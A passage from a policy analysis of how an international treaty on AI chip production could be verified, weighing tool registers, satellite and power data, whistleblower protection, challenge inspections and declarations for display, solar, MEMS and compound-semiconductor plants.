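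Because of that failure, members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, after what one ambassador called a 21-year deadlock. Their working group had agreed on most of its text by August 2026 but had only one session left, in December, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

### What other countries would open

China would expect other countries to open their plants too. If the treaty left out solar, those countries would together open more plants than China. The earlier estimates were about 880 display, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plants worldwide and 230 to 360 in China, which leaves 59 to 74 per cent in other countries.

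| Place | Examples of plants | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wolfspeed's silicon carbide plants; gallium nitride lines for radar | Military work |
| Japan | Rohm's silicon carbide plants; older LCD plants, some now closed | Process secrets; burden on closed sites |
| South Korea | OLED plants of Samsung Display and LG Display | Loss of OLED know-how to Chinese rivals |
| Taiwan | Display and packaging lines of Innolux and AUO | Customers' chip designs; Taiwan's legal status |
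| Europe | Bosch's MEMS plant in Germany; STMicroelectronics' silicon carbide plant in Italy | Car makers' secrets; some military work |

The United States has few display plants, so its most sensitive sites would be those that make compound semiconductors. Raytheon, for example, makes gallium nitride radar chips at its own plant in Massachusetts. The US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If the United States insisted on the same exception for chips, China would demand it too, and either government could then keep inspectors out of any plant. A narrower exception could let the host country cover the radar chips during an inspection but require it to show that every hall was too small, or lacked the equipment, for a hidden AI chip line.

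South Korea's concern would be commercial. Its display makers have lost most of the LCD market to Chinese firms and still have an advantage in some kinds of OLED, which Korean law protects as a national core technology. Seoul could refuse Chinese inspectors, but China could then refuse Korean ones, and few people from other countries know display plants as well as Chinese and Korean inspectors do.

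Taiwan is the hardest case, but a treaty could not sensibly leave it out, because its display makers are the furthest ahead in chip packaging. China would not let Taiwan join as a state, and Taiwan would not let China declare Taiwanese plants. A treaty could follow the example of the IAEA, which has applied nuclear safeguards in Taiwan for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. A similar arrangement for chips would need China's consent, and China might ask for something in return, such as fewer visits to its own plants.

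## Could other measures give the same assurance for less?

Negotiators could avoid most of these disputes by leaving adjacent plants out of the treaty. The argument for this is that a hidden chip line needs machines and parts that very few firms make, so inspectors who tracked those inputs would find the line or cut off its supplies, wherever it was. This argument is fairly strong for printing logic dies, especially outside China, but much weaker for packaging, which is the work that adjacent plants could do best.

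### The narrow supply chain

The argument has three premises: AI chips depend on a few rare inputs, inspectors can track those inputs, and nobody can make AI chips without them. Scher and colleagues rely on it in their notes to Article VI of the MIRI draft. They point out that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They expect the supply chain to be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, though they acknowledge that China is building its own.

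In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips. They think tracking critical equipment, such as extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, could probably prevent covert production for years. This depends on how much the monitoring covers and on whether another way of making the chips becomes practical, perhaps with help from highly capable AI. China's chip industry has changed a lot since they first published the report in November 2024.

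### AI chips without the rarest machines

Fabs can print China's AI chips without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines by using repeated exposures on immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put very pure water between the lens and the wafer. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts the limit of immersion machines at the 7-nanometre node.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, works this way. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the competition for its limited capacity. Even so, analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* think domestic chips could largely replace imports.

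A treaty would therefore have to track immersion machines too, and there are far more of them. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, compared with 48 EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

A hidden line would also need very little of one machine's time. If 80 wafers each have 20 fine layers and each layer takes four exposures, the job requires 6,400 exposures. Vested Finance's *Is China finally building chip machines that threaten ASML?*, an investors' blog post, gives the speed of a current ASML model as 330 wafers an hour. At that speed, the job would take about 19 hours. If the chips were slower and the line needed five times as many wafers, it would take four days. A crude machine running at a twentieth of the ASML model's speed could finish even this larger job in under three months.

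### Keeping track of the inputs

New ASML machines are the easiest to track because one company ships about 180 EUV and immersion machines a year. An immersion machine costs close to $90 million, and the Dutch government already licenses exports of the relevant models, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. A treaty could build its register on those licences.

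The machines already in China are harder to account for. ASML had installed about 1,400 there by late 2023, including measuring equipment and older models, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). If 300 machines in China could print AI logic and the first inventory found 99 per cent of them, three would still be missing, and a hidden production line needs only one.

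An owner could also evade a register by taking a machine apart, reporting it as scrapped and rebuilding it elsewhere. China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines and others bought through intermediaries that hid the buyer, and AI Futures Project notes that Chinese engineers can take DUV machines apart to copy them. Registering each lens separately would make this kind of evasion harder, because the lenses are among the most difficult parts to replace.

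China has now started to make its own immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report from July, identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far behind ASML's. But Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, so other states would have no supplier's records to compare with a Chinese declaration.

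Forecasts differ on how quickly this industry will grow. In June, before the news about Aishengna, AI Futures Project suggested that Chinese immersion machines would be in large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometres in the mid-2030s, and Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. TNW reports that the bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years.

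However, a hidden line would not need commercially successful machines. A government that needed a few hundred wafers, whatever the cost, might get them from a machine no commercial fab would buy. According to AI Futures Project, ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Chinese start-up's light source is three to five years from mass production and that low power is one of the main problems. Low power makes a machine slow, which would matter much less to a secret programme than to a business.

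HBM is no easier to track. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 no Chinese firm was making HBM in volume, yet Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source. A 1,600-chip cluster would need about 8,000 stacks of HBM, which would all fit in a suitcase because each is only about a centimetre across.

Logic dies have also escaped controls. Vested Finance describes how Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through an intermediary before anyone noticed. If each had a third of an H100's computing power, 4,800 of them, less than 0.2 per cent of the stockpile, would match the 1,600-chip cluster.

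Export controls failed to stop those dies. Treaty inspectors inside the fabs and memory plants would have a better chance, though they could not easily find dies and memory that a government had set aside before the treaty began.

### Would the line starve?

A government that wanted to print AI logic in a solar or MEMS plant would have to bring in a lithography machine weighing many tonnes and keep it running. Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that chipmaking tools degrade rapidly without constant maintenance, so cutting off service could eventually disable even a machine that inspectors had lost track of. But a production line that needed only a few days of exposures might finish them before the machine failed.

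The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban new sales of ASML's DUV machines to China and the servicing of those already there. This could make a treaty harder to verify, because the engineers who service the machines are well placed to notice that one has gone, and a ban would send them home. A treaty would do better to let ASML keep servicing registered machines and require it to report any it could not find.

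Packaging, by contrast, needs no rare machine. A government with a secret stock of dies and HBM could use a display maker's packaging line without modifying it. Tracking could prevent this only by keeping dies and memory from going missing, and both have recently reached Huawei without a clear public record. An unmonitored display plant would be more attractive to such a government than an ordinary chip-packaging plant, which would already be monitored under the treaty.

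### Registers, satellites and insiders

With a tool register, inspectors could clear adjacent plants without visiting them. If they can account for every immersion machine in the country at the fabs the treaty already monitors, none is in a display plant. Suppose the 300 machines are in 20 fabs and checking each fab once a year takes 20 inspector-days. At the OPCW's rate of about €9,400 per inspector-day, the checks would cost about €3.8 million a year, and the burden would fall on those fabs.

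The register would be much less useful for the tools that adjacent plants own. Etchers, wafer bonders and plating tools are more common, and China depends less on foreign suppliers for some of them. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese firms have strong sales of etching and deposition tools but make about five lithography machines a year. For a MEMS or packaging line, a full register would therefore be nearly the same as declaring the plant's equipment.

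Satellites can spot a new fab under construction but not a chip line inside an old building. Power data might reveal the line, depending on how much electricity the building normally uses. Suppose a hidden line draws 2 megawatts. In a display plant that normally uses 40 megawatts, the extra 5 per cent could pass for ordinary variation. In a closed plant that uses half a megawatt for lights and security, demand would rise to five times its usual level. Power data would therefore work best at closed LCD and solar plants. The government might control the utility and alter its figures, but it would find it harder to hide the building's heat from an infrared satellite.

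An insider could report a production line that no satellite would reveal. Article X of the MIRI draft protects employees, contractors and suppliers, along with their families and close associates. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting a violation, and it requires members to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the nuclear safeguards system, by contrast, protects informants from their own governments. They also consider paying informants, but warn that governments may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

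If 100 people know about a hidden line and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of a report falls to about 10 per cent. A government could choose loyal staff and keep them from travelling, so the lower figure may be more realistic for a state programme. The thousands of other workers at a busy display plant might notice a locked hall but would have no reason to think it broke a treaty.

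Another option is to track the few people who have the skills needed for advanced chipmaking, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. If several lithography specialists left a fab to work at a solar company, inspectors would have a reason to ask why. Such tracking would be far more intrusive for the engineers than a form about tools.

### Challenge inspections

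A satellite image or an informant's report is most useful if inspectors can follow it up. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member with a concern about compliance request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory, even if the site isn't on any list.

The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The inspected state cannot refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter. During that time, inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours, under managed access.

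By the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no member had requested a challenge inspection. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to test samples in England, but it did not demand an inspection in Russia. In Syria, the OPCW relied on specially created teams instead.

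States have several reasons to hesitate before requesting these inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states don't request them when a great power backs the violator. A request may also reveal an intelligence source, and the accused state may respond with a challenge of its own. The delay before access can reach five days, which may be long enough for the accused state to move the evidence. If inspectors then find nothing, that state can say that they have cleared it.

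A simple calculation shows how much this last risk matters. Suppose that finding a violation is worth G to the accuser and that finding nothing costs it C. If x is the chance that the inspection finds a violation, the request is worthwhile only if

x > C/(G + C)

If G is four times C, x must be above 20 per cent for a request to be worthwhile. An accuser that sees a 30 per cent chance of a hidden line, and a 50 per cent chance that inspectors would find it if it existed, has an x of 15 per cent and would not request an inspection. If the plant had declared its tools, inspectors could look for an undeclared machine instead of trying to work out what the whole plant was doing. If that raised their chance of finding the line to 80 per cent, x would be 24 per cent and the request would be worthwhile.

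The MIRI draft makes challenge inspections harder to start than the Convention does. A single member of the Executive Council can block one under the draft, whereas the Convention requires 31 votes to do so.

| Measure | Coverage of adjacent plants | Cost | Intrusiveness | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of lithography machines | Good for hidden logic lines, poor for packaging and interposers | About €4 million a year in the example | Low, since checks take place at fabs | High for the first inventory and for machines made at home |
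| Satellite and power data | Good for empty buildings, poor for busy ones | Low for states that already have satellites | Low | Little for satellites, high for power data |
| Whistleblower protection | Any plant, but unpredictable | Low | Low for firms, higher if inspectors track engineers | Little from the accused state, but other states must offer asylum |
| Challenge inspections | Any plant that a state is willing to name | About €5.5 million for 20 visits to large plants | High | The accused state must open the site and, under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree |

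The last cost assumes that each visit takes 29 inspector-days, as estimated earlier for a large panel plant. Together, these measures would cost far less than annual visits to every adjacent plant in China.

### Inspections without an accuser

Because states are reluctant to accuse one another, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. An international network would monitor power grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that companies supplied voluntarily. The plan came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used a database of arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

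Inspections triggered by a fixed rule could suit display, compound-semiconductor, solar and MEMS plants, because inspectors could visit without anyone accusing the owner of cheating. China has asked that chemical inspectors have less discretion in judging results, so it might also prefer a fixed rule to a political decision.

The proposal is only a sketch, though, and does not say how to calibrate the triggers. Suppose one of 1,000 plants has a hidden line, and each year the trigger has an 80 per cent chance of flagging it but also flags 2 per cent of the plants without one. It would produce about 20 false alarms a year and 0.8 real ones, so about 4 per cent of alarms would be real. Those alarms would also use up the MIRI draft's quota of 20 challenge inspections in one country.

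A trigger based on computing activity would also miss the factory, because a line can make AI chips without running any. Power and trade data are more relevant, but governments often control the power data, and trade data leave out tools that a country makes for itself. The proposal draws on the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban, which has 337 facilities. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but a small chip line produces no comparable signal.

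A government that knew the threshold could keep its line just below it. The United States and China might also be unwilling to accept a trigger they could not veto. Clear events would make better triggers than statistical anomalies. If a registered lithography machine were missing for a week, for example, inspectors could automatically gain the right to visit its last known site.

### What a declared baseline adds

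Satellites, trade data and informants produce alarms, and most alarms about display, compound-semiconductor, solar and MEMS plants would be false. For example, lorries arriving at a closed display plant might be delivering chip-making tools, or a new owner might be moving in. If the state had already declared the sale, the inspectorate could clear that alarm without a visit.

If declarations explained 15 of the 20 false alarms in the example, five would remain alongside the 0.8 real ones, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from about 4 to 14 per cent. But a cheat could also declare an innocent explanation. If that fooled the inspectorate half the time, the share would fall to about 7 per cent and half the real alarms would go unanswered. The inspectorate should therefore give an explained alarm lower priority, and dismiss it only if other evidence supports the explanation.

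Declarations would also help insiders report violations. If a plant had declared a building empty, a worker who knew it was not would have something specific to report, as long as the treaty let employees see that part of their own plant's declaration.

This reply is strongest for display plants. They are sold often, some have large empty cleanrooms, and their owners are adding packaging lines for legitimate reasons. These facts would all cause false alarms, and a register of lithography machines would miss the packaging lines.

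The reply is fairly strong for MEMS plants. Satellites would show little about a small working plant, so most alarms would come from sales records and employees, and inspectors would need the plant's list of tools to interpret them. The list would settle fewer cases than at a display plant, because a deep etcher or a bonder nearly always has an innocent use at a MEMS plant.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for compound-semiconductor plants that use silicon wafers and could make interposers, but weak for other compound-semiconductor plants. Equipment for silicon logic would look out of place in a plant that makes LEDs on sapphire, with or without a declaration.

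A hidden logic line in a solar plant would need a lithography machine, so a good register of those machines is more likely to catch it than several hundred declarations from solar firms. Declarations could explain many of the false alarms that solar plants would produce as they closed, reopened and changed hands, but few of those alarms would be worth investigating.
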